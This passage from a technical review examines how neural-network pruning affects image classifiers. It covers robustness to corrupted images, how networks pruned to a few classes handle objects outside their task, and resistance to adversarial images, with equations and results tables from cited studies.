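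The filter-pruning ratios that Mitra and colleagues report are harder to interpret because they apply only to selected layers. The researchers pruned the first layer and the last six of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers. In ResNet-110, they pruned only the first layer of each block in the first of three stages.

Based on the networks' standard designs, this removes roughly 3% of the weights in ResNet-110 and 79% of those in VGG-16. The first stage of ResNet-110 has 18 blocks, each with two layers of 16 × 16 × 9 = 2,304 weights, or 82,944 weights in total. Removing 70% of the filters in a block's first layer removes 70% of the weights in both layers, because the second layer loses the matching input channels. That is about 58,000 of the network's 1.7 million weights.

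A ratio of 70% therefore shrank VGG-16 much more than it shrank the filter-pruned ResNet-110. The VGG-16 result is evidence that a much smaller network can keep its average accuracy under corruption. The filter-pruned ResNet-110 was unsurprisingly about as robust as the original, since it was almost the same size.

### Does the way of retraining decide the outcome?

Diffenderfer and colleagues compared six methods on five kinds of network at five pruning ratios. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 for each combination, 750 in total.

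| Method | What happens to the weights | Accuracy on corrupted images compared with unpruned networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Remove the smallest once after training, then train the rest briefly | Lower, especially at high ratios |
| Gradual pruning | Remove the smallest in many steps during training | Lower, especially at high ratios |
| Weight rewinding | After each cut, reset the rest to their values from early in training and train again in full | Moderately higher |
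| Learning-rate rewinding | After each cut, keep the current values and repeat the full training schedule | Moderately higher |
| Edgepopup and biprop | Keep random starting weights and learn only which ones to remove | Higher, even when accuracy on ordinary images is slightly lower |

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. It starts high and falls during training, so fine-tuning at the end makes only small changes, whereas the rewinding methods return to a higher rate and make large ones.

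The researchers also added noise of one spatial frequency at a time to the test images, from broad waves of brightness to fine grain. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised the error by up to 10 percentage points at some frequencies. Edgepopup and biprop lowered it at nearly every frequency, by up to 50 points.

More training could explain part of the benefit of rewinding. Each round removed 20% of the remaining weights, so removing 95% takes 14 rounds. With learning-rate rewinding, the weights would then have gone through almost 15 full training schedules, compared with one for the unpruned network. But after each cut, weight rewinding undoes most of the training, and it also improved robustness, so longer training of the weights can't be the whole explanation.

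Edgepopup and biprop search for a good small network inside a large untrained one, so their results don't show whether pruning preserves the behaviour of a trained network. They also used 250 passes through the data, while the unpruned networks used 100 or 160.

Retraining doesn't seem to explain why the other two studies disagree. Liebenwein and colleagues found harm even though they repeated the full training schedule after every cut, which is learning-rate rewinding. Mitra and colleagues found almost no harm with short fine-tuning, which did worse than rewinding in the comparison of six methods.

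Later work also shows how extra training can make pruning look beneficial. In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) adapted three networks from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then compressed them in various ways. They measured corruption error relative to the original network:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{original}}}$$

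*E* is the error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*. Multiplying by 100 and averaging over the corruptions gives 100 for the original, and lower values are better.

| Change to the network | Further training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of weights removed | Yes | 88.0 | 98.0 |
| Weights replaced by 16 shared values | Yes | 89.6 | 96.5 |
| Training that imitates 8-bit storage | Yes | 88.1 | 94.6 |
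| 8-bit storage | No | 105.5 | 109.0 |

Pruning did about as well on CIFAR-10-C as two changes that involve further training but remove no weights, and slightly worse on CIFAR-100-C. The pruned networks also did better than the originals on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where average accuracy rose from 85.2% to 88.2%. The originals were probably not fully trained, since their training lasted at most 30 passes through the data and could stop earlier, and the original VGG-19 reached only 72% on CIFAR-10.

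Not every network improved. MobileNetV2 is a small network designed for phones and similar devices. After pruning, its corruption error on CIFAR-10-C rose to 105.1, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 90% to 88.9%.

### Network size and shape

Diffenderfer and colleagues propose that pruning can preserve or improve robustness only if the original network is large enough for the task. They point out that pruning did more harm to smaller networks in the experiments by Liebenwein and colleagues.

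Larger networks lost less prune potential under corruption in only some of the comparisons. On ImageNet, the average prune potential fell by 22 points for ResNet-18 and by 5 for the much larger ResNet-101. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 18 points for both ResNet-20 and ResNet-110, although the standard ResNet-110 has about six times as many weights. It also fell by 17 points for VGG-16 but by only 2 for WRN-16-8, the smaller network.

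The network's width and depth may also matter. WRN-16-8 has only 16 layers, most of them with eight times the usual number of channels. Liebenwein and colleagues suggest that noise may spread across a wide layer and do less damage, and that a network with few layers has fewer chances to amplify it. Mitra and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the channel-pruned ResNet-164. They suspect that the information needed to cope with corruption is spread over many channels, which would favour wide networks. Neither group tested this by changing only the width. VGG-16's widest layers are about as wide as WRN-16-8's, so width alone doesn't explain the difference.

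Even WRN-16-8 was less robust when the researchers removed whole filters. When they chose filters by weight magnitude, its prune potential was 86.2% on ordinary images, 75.7% on average under corruption, and 36.6% under the worst corruption. When the score also used activations, the figures were higher, at 86.9%, 86.6% and 66.7%. The loss of robustness matters for small devices, which often depend on filter pruning for speed.

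### How strict is a margin of half a percentage point?

Two unpruned networks that differ only in their random starting weights will not score exactly the same. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained three unpruned ResNet-18 networks in the same way. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.03 points on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.46 points on CIFAR-10-C.

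A margin of 0.5 points is therefore very generous on ordinary images but very tight on corrupted ones. If accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is normally distributed with that standard deviation, the difference in accuracy between two unpruned networks has a standard deviation of 0.65 points. The second network would then fall more than 0.5 points behind the first about 22% of the time. Three networks give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but accuracy on individual corruptions probably varies more between networks than the average over all corruptions does.

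Some of the drop in prune potential could therefore be chance, especially in the column for the worst corruption, because it reports the lowest of many uncertain results. But chance doesn't explain why noise was so often the worst corruption, or why, on some corruptions, no pruned ResNet-20 passed the test in any of three repetitions. When Liebenwein and colleagues tried margins from 0 to 5 points for ResNet-20, prune potential rose with the margin but still differed greatly between corruptions.

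### Removing 80% to 90% of the weights

Ueno and colleagues tested whether a different way of training and scoring could preserve robustness at high pruning ratios. They gradually removed weights over 220 passes from a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 90% of the weights. The last column shows the difference in excess error, as measured by Liebenwein and colleagues.

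| Images | Method | Loss on ordinary images | Loss on corrupted images | Extra loss under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Optimal Brain Damage | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hessian-Aware Pruning | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | AdaSAP | 6.5 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | New method | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | Optimal Brain Damage | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | Hessian-Aware Pruning | 2.3 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
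| ImageNet-100 | AdaSAP | 10.6 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | New method | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The three existing methods lost about 3 more points of accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 images than on ordinary ones. AdaSAP was an exception on CIFAR-100, where it lost 18.5 points on ordinary images and 15.7 on corrupted ones. The extra loss under corruption can therefore disappear when accuracy on ordinary images falls far enough.

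All the networks were trained with a sharpness-aware method. At each step, this method shifts the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights for which small changes raise the loss only slightly.

Pruning weakens this effect because the shift can only change the remaining weights. If *d* is the original number of weights and *s* the pruning ratio, a shift of length ρ changes each remaining weight by roughly $\rho\sqrt{2/(\pi(1-s)d)}$. Averaged over all *d* original weights, counting removed ones as zero, the change is

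$$\rho\,(1-s)\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(1-s)d}} = \rho\,\sqrt{1-s}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}.$$

At a pruning ratio $s$ of 90%, this is 32% of its value in the unpruned network. Ueno and colleagues restore it by dividing ρ by $\sqrt{1-s}$, which makes the shift about 3.2 times as long.

They also changed the importance score. The new score multiplies the curvature of the loss by the weight's absolute value, where Optimal Brain Damage uses the weight's square, so it ranks small weights in sensitive positions higher.

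Most of the improvement on corrupted images came from the new score, which the paper presents as an optional addition. With the same training on ImageNet-100, replacing the score from Optimal Brain Damage with the new one raised accuracy on corrupted images from 39.6% to 42.9%. Adjusting ρ then raised it to 43.2%, a smaller change than the variation between runs. On ordinary images, the new score raised accuracy by only 1.3 points.

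In earlier experiments, the choice of score often made little difference to accuracy on ordinary images after retraining. Ueno and colleagues found that it mattered more on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. But they didn't compare the new score with the most common choices, plain magnitude pruning and a Taylor score.

### Training on corrupted images

Liebenwein and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of robustness by training and retraining on corrupted images. For each training image, they randomly chose one of eight corruptions or left the image unchanged. They kept seven other corruptions for testing, including Gaussian noise, fog and frost. The table shows the average prune potential on corrupted test images, with the result for the worst corruption in brackets.

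| Network | Units removed, by magnitude | Ordinary training | Training with corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Weights | 66.7% (0%) | 84.7% (72.6%) |
| VGG-16 | Weights | 80.9% (0%) | 97.0% (96.8%) |
| WRN-16-8 | Weights | 95.7% (90.0%) | 97.0% (96.8%) |
| ResNet-20 | Filters | 55.3% (0%) | 34.4% (7.1%) |
| VGG-16 | Filters | 66.3% (0%) | 41.5% (0%) |
| WRN-16-8 | Filters | 75.7% (36.6%) | 64.8% (24.4%) |

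Training on corrupted images almost removed the problem for weight pruning, but average prune potential fell for filter pruning by magnitude. The pruned networks didn't necessarily become less accurate in fog or noise, because the original networks also trained on corrupted images and should have set a higher standard. The two columns also cover different sets of corruptions. Still, the filter results don't support a general claim that this training makes heavy pruning safe.

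The test was also limited because the training and test corruptions, though different, came from the same four families (noise, blur, weather and digital effects). Training on impulse and shot noise, for example, prepares a network well for Gaussian noise. Liebenwein and colleagues expect larger losses when a shift is unlike anything in the training images.

Diffenderfer and colleagues combined pruning with AugMix, a training method that blends several altered copies of an image and avoids the alterations used in CIFAR-10-C. A wide ResNet-18 with about 95% of its weights removed reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, more than 2 points above a leading unpruned network that also used AugMix. This shows that a heavily pruned network can be robust, but the two networks had different designs, so pruning may not explain the higher accuracy.

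The researchers also used the memory saved by pruning to store several networks. Six pruned networks together reached 92.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and needed 54 megabytes, compared with 92.2% and 94 megabytes for the previous best single network. Three of the six were trained with AugMix and three with added noise. For each batch of 100 test images, the system used the three networks whose training images best matched the batch's mix of coarse and fine detail. The researchers note that the memory savings would require specialised hardware.

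On the basis of their results, Liebenwein and colleagues give four guidelines:

- Don't prune if unexpected shifts may occur in use.
- Prune moderately if you know some of the shifts in advance.
- Prune fully only if training and pruning can account for all of them.
- Include altered images in retraining.

They also recommend holding back whole kinds of shift for testing, as well as individual images.

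Taken literally, the first guideline would rule out pruning for almost any outdoor camera, because nobody can list every condition it will operate in. That seems too strict, since the average extra loss was often only a few points and WRN-16-8 lost very little. The guideline also depends on the original network being an option. If it doesn't fit on the device, engineers need to compare the pruned network with a small network trained from scratch, which may be no more robust.

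### Networks pruned for a few classes

None of these five studies used class-subset pruning. In the ImageNet-100 experiment, Ueno and colleagues trained, pruned and tested on the same 100 classes, so pruning did not narrow the set of classes. The experiments with CAP'NN, CRISP and NuWa did prune for chosen classes, but used only ordinary images. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence on whether a network pruned for pedestrians and cars recognises them in fog or noise as well as the original does.

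Research on general pruning offers some indirect evidence on whether a score computed on clear images might remove filters that are useful mainly in noise. Liebenwein and colleagues compared weight magnitude, which needs no images, with a score that also uses activations on a small batch of images. The score that used images was not consistently worse under corruption. Average prune potential for ResNet-20 was 66.7% with weight magnitude and 70.4% with the score that used images, compared with 80.9% and 80.7% for VGG-16, and 63.6% and 57.8% for ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

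This is only partly reassuring for class-subset pruning. The small batch represented all the classes in the task, and the network went through a full round of retraining after every cut. CAP'NN and the goal-driven method by Kaplan and Bulbul don't retrain, so they can't compensate for losing a filter that the network needs only on noisy images. A narrower task might need fewer weights, but pruning to a higher ratio would use up that advantage.

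A direct test would not need new photographs. Ueno and colleagues made their corrupted version of ImageNet-100 by selecting its classes from ImageNet-C, and the same can be done for any list of ImageNet classes. For a fair comparison, the original network would also have to be restricted to the classes kept in pruning, as with ordinary images.

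## What does a network pruned for a few classes do with an object outside its task?

A network pruned to recognise cars and trucks will still be shown pedestrians. The original network had an output for them, but class-subset pruning, unlike general pruning, may have removed it.

Suppose a pedestrian produces logits of 1 for "car", 0 for "truck" and 5 for "pedestrian". Deleting the "pedestrian" output then makes "car" the confident answer, as deleting "deer" did in the earlier example:

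| Network | Car | Truck | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| "Pedestrian" output deleted | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |

Each remaining probability is divided by the total that the kept classes had before:

$$p'_{\text{car}} = \frac{p_{\text{car}}}{1 - p_{\text{pedestrian}}} = \frac{0.0179}{0.0244} = 0.73$$

With two kept classes, the new confidence depends only on the difference between their logits. The network would be 73% confident in "car" whether the deleted logit had been 5 or 50. If the logits for "car" and "truck" were 3 and 0, it would be 95% confident.

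### Losing features as well as the name

Pruning inside the network can also change the remaining logits. Some units lower the logit of a kept class, like the one that responded to upright figures in the earlier car example. If removing such units raised the pedestrian's "car" logit from 1 to 4, the confidence would rise from 73% to 98%. But pruning could also remove units that raise the pedestrian's "car" logit, which would lower the confidence.

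Researchers can separate the two effects by deleting the unused outputs before pruning anything else. Yeom and colleagues did this when they specialised ImageNet networks for three random classes. They deleted the other 997 outputs, then pruned the inner units and measured accuracy on the three kept classes. Running images of the removed classes through the same networks would have shown how pruning the inner units affects the networks' response to those images.

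Class unlearning shows what can happen when only the features change. The method in *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* finds filters that respond more strongly to the class to be deleted than to the others, then shrinks their weights but leaves the class's output in place. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with and without training that makes the filters in a layer as different from one another as possible.

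| Filters weakened in each layer | Deleted class, special training | Other classes, special training | Deleted class, ordinary training | Other classes, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.7% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 92.3% |
| 3% | 16.1% | 91.9% | 76.4% | 92.2% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 90.3% | 43.3% | 89.6% |

Weakening 5% of the filters made the specially trained network misname every image of the deleted class. With ordinary training, the network still recognised 43% of those images, probably because its classes share more filters. A network pruned for a few classes may therefore keep many features of the removed classes.

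The paper's stated goal is to make the network respond to the deleted class as a network retrained without that class would. The paper doesn't report which wrong labels the network gave images of the deleted class, or with what confidence. Matching a retrained network is also a standard for privacy rather than safety, since a network trained without pedestrians may still misclassify them with high confidence.

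Work on splitting networks into one module per class shows the effect of losing features more directly. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) describes a network that keeps only the filters for one class but still has all its outputs. This network assigns every image to that class, so the method adds a new output layer that turns the result into a yes-or-no answer. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) addresses the same problem by using images of other classes to restore some of the removed parts. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) applies a similar remedy to networks that process sequences.

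*Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* gives a more encouraging result, although its figures look bad at first. It tests yes-or-no modules on sets of images in which half show one class and half show the other nine. The first module scores 98% when the chosen class is its own and about 44% when it is any other. But 44% is what a module that recognises only its own class should score. Asked to find class 1, a perfect module for class 0 would miss all the class 1 images and correctly reject eight of the nine other classes:

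$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{8}{9} = 44.4\%$$

The low scores therefore suggest that these modules reject almost all images of other classes. A small network can do this, at least when "no" is one of its possible outputs.

A traffic-sign experiment in *CATRO* (2021) suggests that much of the information about removed classes can survive pruning. *CATRO* selected channels for recognising speed-limit signs, then retrained the network on direction signs. The network's accuracy was only 0.54% lower than with channels selected for direction signs. Retraining may have rebuilt some of the missing features, so the result doesn't show how the network would have treated direction signs beforehand.

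### Recognising that an object is unknown

In open-set recognition, a network must name objects from known classes and reject everything else. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, explain that softmax is poorly suited to this because it always produces a most likely known class, and rejecting low-confidence answers removes only the uncertain ones. They found that such rejection helps somewhat, but that only a small fraction of unknown objects produce low probabilities for every class.

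Their alternative, OpenMax, uses the pattern of logits across all classes. An image of a hammerhead shark, for example, also produces fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. OpenMax averages the logits of correctly classified training images to get a typical pattern for each class. It then uses the distance between a new image's pattern and the typical one to estimate the probability that the image is an outlier.

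Class-subset pruning removes most of the information that OpenMax uses. When a network with 1,000 outputs classifies an image as "hammerhead", OpenMax can use the other 999 logits to check the result, compared with only two in a network pruned to three outputs. OpenMax would therefore probably work less well on the pruned network than on the original.

Out-of-distribution detection is a closely related task. A detector gives each image a score for how familiar it seems and rejects images below a threshold. The simplest score is the highest softmax probability. The energy score instead adds up the exponentials of the logits without normalising them:

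$$S(x) = \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

This score can preserve information that softmax discards. Suppose a real car produces logits of 6 for "car" and 1 for "truck", and compare it with the pedestrian from the example above:

| Image and network | Confidence in "car" | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Car, "pedestrian" output deleted | 0.99 | 6.0 |
| Pedestrian, "pedestrian" output deleted | 0.73 | 1.3 |
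| Pedestrian, after inner pruning raises the "car" logit to 4 | 0.98 | 4.0 |

A threshold of 5 would reject the pedestrian easily in the second row and by a much smaller margin in the third. The energy score can partly compensate for a deleted output, but it can't restore features that pruning has removed.

Researchers usually report two measures of detection. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random familiar image scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. If three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.5, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

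The other measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar images pass, so lower values are better. Some papers reverse the definition. *MorphSNN* (2026), for example, sets the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar images and counts the familiar ones that are wrongly rejected, so its figures aren't comparable with the others.

FPR95 is easier to relate to a device in use. The social-media user whose photos motivated CAP'NN encountered things outside seven main classes 7% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 observations would include 70 out-of-task objects and 930 familiar ones. A detector with an FPR95 of 35% would accept roughly 25 of the 70 out-of-task objects and reject almost 50 of the familiar ones.

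### Unknown objects that resemble known ones

Unknown objects are hardest to detect when they look like something the network knows. *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020) notes that unknown classes from the same dataset are harder to reject than images from a different dataset. In *Sparsity as a Key* (2026), a detector for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 26% on OpenImage-O, a collection of unfamiliar objects, but 82% on SSB-Hard, which was chosen for its similarity to the known classes. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) report the same difficulty with industrial data rather than photographs.

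Class-subset pruning can create many such cases. A network that keeps one breed of dog and removes the others will encounter dogs that differ only slightly from the breed it kept. Because the original network was trained to tell these breeds apart, the removed ones should be easier to reject than similar breeds absent from the training data, but only while the relevant features survive pruning.

Retraining could make a pruned network more overconfident about objects outside its task. *Pool of Experts* (2021) studies small specialist networks that learn from a larger network instead of being pruned from it. A specialist for cats and foxes can become overconfident about dogs if it trains only on the correct labels for cats and foxes. The remedy is to train the specialist to copy the larger network's outputs for cats and foxes, including on images of other animals, where neither output stands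 out. CRISP and several other class-subset methods retrain on images of the kept classes, so they may face the same risk.

### Can removing weights make unfamiliar objects easier to detect?

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, argue that pruning can help. They observed that a familiar image gets its logit from a limited set of units, while an unfamiliar image also triggers many others in an erratic way. Their method leaves these less useful connections out of the last layer. It ranks each weight by its average contribution to a class:

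$$v_{ic} = \mathbb{E}\left[w_{ic}\, h_i(x)\right]$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of unit *i* and $w_{ic}$ is its weight to class *c*. A weight of 0.5 from a unit with average activation 2 contributes 1, while a weight of −2 from a unit with average activation 0.1 contributes −0.2. DICE keeps the first weight over the second, whereas magnitude pruning would keep the second.

Leaving out erratic contributions makes the logit less variable. If 100 independent units each contribute a variance of 0.1, the logit's variance is 10. Dropping 70 of them reduces the variance to 3 and the standard deviation from 3.2 to 1.7. The scores of unfamiliar images vary less as a result, so fewer of them overlap with the scores of familiar ones.

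Sun and Li tested this on an ImageNet ResNet-50, using unfamiliar images of animals, plants, scenes and textures. They also tried other ways of removing 70% of the last layer's weights or input units. They used the energy score throughout and did no retraining.

| Removed from the last layer | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| Weights with the lowest contributions (DICE) | 34.8% | 90.8% |
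| Smallest weights | 52.8% | 87.1% |
| Random weights | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| Random units | 83.9% | 65.0% |
| Units with the smallest weights | 90.8% | 49.2% |

Removing well-chosen weights improved detection considerably, but removing whole units by weight magnitude reduced it to chance. This matters for small devices, because speeding up a network on them often requires removing whole units. The last row is an extreme case, though, because the network lost most of its final features and was not retrained afterwards. It may also have become poor at recognising familiar objects.

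DICE changes only how the familiarity score is calculated. It isn't meant to shrink the network, and engineers can keep the complete last layer for naming objects. Its results also depend on how much is pruned. On CIFAR-100, removing just 10% of the last layer's weights clearly improved detection, while removing 99% made it worse again.

DICE seems to conflict with the concern about units that count against a kept class, since it removes the most negative contributions first. Sun and Li also tested a version that kept both the highest and the lowest contributions. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 59.9%, compared with 49.7% for the standard version, so keeping the strongly negative contributions did more harm than good on these unfamiliar images. Removed classes are different because the original network learned features specifically to recognise them, and a consistent response to pedestrians,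 for example, isn't the kind of noise that DICE is designed to remove.

Pruning throughout the network can also help. In *Average of Pruning*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used weight rewinding and removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in each round. On CIFAR-10, this general pruning reduced a ResNet-18's FPR95 from 50.0% to 46.2% and raised its AUROC from 91.6% to 92.9%. Averaging the weights over the last part of training brought a small further improvement.

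One proposed explanation is that large networks learn many weak features that also occur in unfamiliar images. In a simplified model, one feature distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar images and 50,000 weak ones don't. With all the features, the classifier's output averages 6 for familiar images and 5 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so the two groups overlap heavily. With only the distinctive feature, the averages are 1 and 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap less. But accuracy on familiar images falls from 99% to 84%, because the weak features helped classify them.

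The experiments show a similar limit, with detection improving at moderate pruning ratios but worsening at very high ones. Random pruning made detection worse. On ImageNet, with 80% of a ResNet-50's weights removed, the full method raised AUROC by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points when the score was softmax confidence.

The choice of score can matter more than pruning. On CIFAR-10, switching from softmax confidence to the energy score reduced the unpruned ResNet-18's FPR95 from 50.0% to 35.2%. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, however, the energy score did worse than softmax confidence in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and better in Sun and Li's. A pruned network therefore needs testing with more than one score.

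*Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) later pruned both weights and neurons to improve out-of-distribution detection. But the benefit isn't universal. ASH, a method that sets many of an image's activations to zero, reached an AUROC of only 52% in the vision transformer tested in *Sparsity as a Key*.

In an analogous study of text classification, *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) pruned a language model that sorts requests by purpose. On banking questions, AUROC with the energy score rose from 86.1% to 89.3%. The model had to reject requests from the quarter of classes withheld from its training, whereas an image network pruned for a few classes learned the removed classes before pruning.

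### A "none of these" output

Engineers can also give the network an output for everything outside its task. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes specialist networks that each have a "dustbin" class for this purpose. That system also includes a general network that selects which specialists to use, and a small device may not have room for the general network.

Training such an output requires images of many different things. *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* adds a reject class to each of its specialists and uses only a sample of the available reject images, because they far outnumber those of any other class. To correct for the sampling, it adds the logarithm of the sampling ratio to the reject logit. If training uses one reject image in 20, the correction is ln 20, or about 3, which multiplies the reject class's term in the softmax formula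 by 20. According to the paper, the class is still hard to learn because its images vary so much.

Bendale and Boult point out that an "other" class can cover known unknowns, but nobody can collect examples of every possible unknown object. Class-subset pruning has an advantage because the removed classes are known and labelled images of them already exist. For example, images of pedestrians can still serve as examples of "other" after the pedestrian class is removed.

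A simpler option is to keep the original outputs and add up the probabilities of the unwanted classes. In the opening example, "none of these" would receive 98%. For a ResNet-50 pruned to ten classes, this means keeping 990 extra outputs with 2,048 weights each, or about 2 million weights. But these outputs may become unreliable if pruning removes the units they depend on.

### An experiment on the removed classes

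We found no direct test in which researchers prune a network for a few classes, run images of the removed classes through it, and report how many it accepts. *Multiobjective Evolutionary Pruning of Deep Neural Networks with Transfer Learning* (2023) measures how pruning affects the detection of unfamiliar images, but takes those images from other datasets. An experiment on removed classes would need several networks to separate the possible causes.

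| Network | Outputs | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Original | All, with unwanted classes added up as "none of these" | – | Reference |
| B. Original | Kept classes only | A | Effect of losing the names |
| C. Pruned for the kept classes, not retrained | Kept classes only | B | Effect of losing inner units |
| D. Same number of units removed at random, not retrained | Kept classes only | C | Whether the choice of units matters |
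| E. Original, retrained on the kept classes | Kept classes only | B | Effect of retraining |
| F. Pruned and retrained on the kept classes | Kept classes only | E | Effect of pruning when both networks are retrained |
| G. Pruned and retrained with images of some removed classes | Kept classes and "none of these" | F | Benefit of a trained rejection output |

Network B is the most important comparison. Without it, researchers might blame the pruning method for a confident mistake by the pruned network that came entirely from the deleted outputs.

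ImageNet already contains the necessary photographs. Its 50,000 validation images include 50 from each class, so a network that keeps ten classes would have 500 in-task images and 49,500 out-of-task ones. The researchers should repeat the experiment with several lists of classes, including some with classes closely related to the removed ones. They should also test Network G on removed classes left out of its training, since it could have learned to reject only the ones it has seen.

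For each network, the researchers would set a threshold that accepts 95% of the in-task images and measure FPR95 and AUROC with both softmax confidence and the energy score. They should also test the pruned networks with the original network's threshold, because pruning can shift all the scores and an engineer might forget to adjust the threshold. Results for each removed class would matter more than the average over the 990 classes, because a network could reject almost all out-of-task images and still accept most images of one dangerous class, such as motorcycles classified as bicycles.

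If networks B and C accepted similar shares of every removed class, inner pruning would do little extra harm, and engineers could focus on restoring a way to reject objects. If C accepted a larger share, the importance score would also need to protect the features that distinguish removed classes from kept ones. If C accepted a smaller share, the benefit that Sun and Li, and Cheng and colleagues, found for unfamiliar images would extend to class-subset pruning.

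## Does pruning weaken resistance to adversarial images, and what can be proved?

Fog and sensor noise arise by accident, but an attacker designs an adversarial image to make the network fail. Researchers usually limit how much the attacker may change. If δ lists the changes to an image's pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, the most common limit is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon.$$

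Every colour value in the image may change at once, each by at most ε. With ε = 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, that limit is about 3% of the value's range.

These small changes add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose a simple two-class network computes the gap between its logits as a weighted sum of these values, and the weights have an average size of 0.02. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction can shift the gap by 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 1.9. That is enough to overturn an answer the network gives with 85% confidence. Removing weights reduces the shift the attacker can achieve, but it may also reduce the gap the attacker has to close, so pruning could strengthen or weaken resistance.

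The standard attack, projected gradient descent, computes how the loss depends on each pixel value and moves each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then trims any change larger than ε and repeats. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so a stronger attack may lower it.

### Why early results pointed both ways

*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) summarises contradictory results from earlier studies. One study removed the smallest weights and found that heavy pruning substantially reduced robustness. Another removed whole structures from ordinarily trained networks and reported robustness competitive with that of networks trained specifically to resist attacks.

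Weak attacks may explain some of the favourable results. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024), a survey and benchmark, points out that one study with a favourable result used only a single-step attack. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) warns that some apparent robustness from pruning fades when the attacker adapts to the defence.

How the original network was trained also matters. In experiments by Sehwag and colleagues, an ordinarily trained VGG-16 classified 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but none under attack with ε = 8/255, so pruning it can't reduce its robustness at this ε any further. Adversarial training, the main defence, attacks the network during training and minimises the loss on the attacked images. It gave VGG-16 a robust accuracy of 51.9%, with 82.7% on ordinary images. The question of whether pruning weakens resistance therefore applies mainly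 to adversarially trained networks.

### HYDRA: pruning with robustness as the goal

HYDRA keeps all the original classes, so it isn't class-subset pruning. But a stated goal, robustness, decides which weights it keeps, which makes it task-guided in the broader sense. After adversarial training, it looks for the mask *m*, a list of ones and zeros, that gives the lowest loss under attack:

$$\min_{m}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\bigl(y,f_{\theta\odot m}(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert m\rVert_0\le k$$

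Here ℓ is the training loss, θ contains the original weights and *k* is the number of weights to keep. There are too many masks to try them all, so HYDRA gives each weight an importance score and learns the scores by gradient descent. At each step, it computes the loss using only the *k* weights with the highest scores, then updates the scores of all the weights, so a weight outside the top *k* can return. Because the loss comes from a network that already lacks the low-scoring weights, the scores can account for the combined effect of removing weights, unlike a Taylor score computed once before pruning.

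The scores start in proportion to the weights, so the search begins close to magnitude pruning. Random starting scores worked much worse. After 20 passes through the data, HYDRA fixes the mask and retrains the remaining weights on attacked images.

The table shows accuracy for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The magnitude-pruned networks and the small ones trained from scratch also had adversarial training.

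| Weights removed | HYDRA, ordinary images | HYDRA, attacked images | Magnitude, ordinary images | Magnitude, attacked images | Small network from scratch, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.9% | 82.7% | 51.9% | – |
| 90% | 80.5% | 49.5% | 78.8% | 47.7% | 45.6% |
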